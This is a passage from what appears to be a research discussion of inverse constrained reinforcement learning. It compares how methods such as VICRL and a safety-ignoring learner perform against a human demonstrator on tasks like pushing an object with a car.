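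| Push an object with a car | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 |

Neither method came close to earning a good reward with no violations, as the person did, except perhaps VICRL on the circle task. On the first task, VICRL had a higher cost than the learner that ignored safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros discuss CoCoRL but did not test it, and each of their experiments used only one task, so they can't show what pooling demonstrations from different tasks would add. The experiments do suggest that good results with simulated experts may not carry over to human demonstrations. However, part of the gap between the learners and the person has nothing to do with constraints, since even the learner that ignored safety earned only a fifth of the person's reward on the pushing task.
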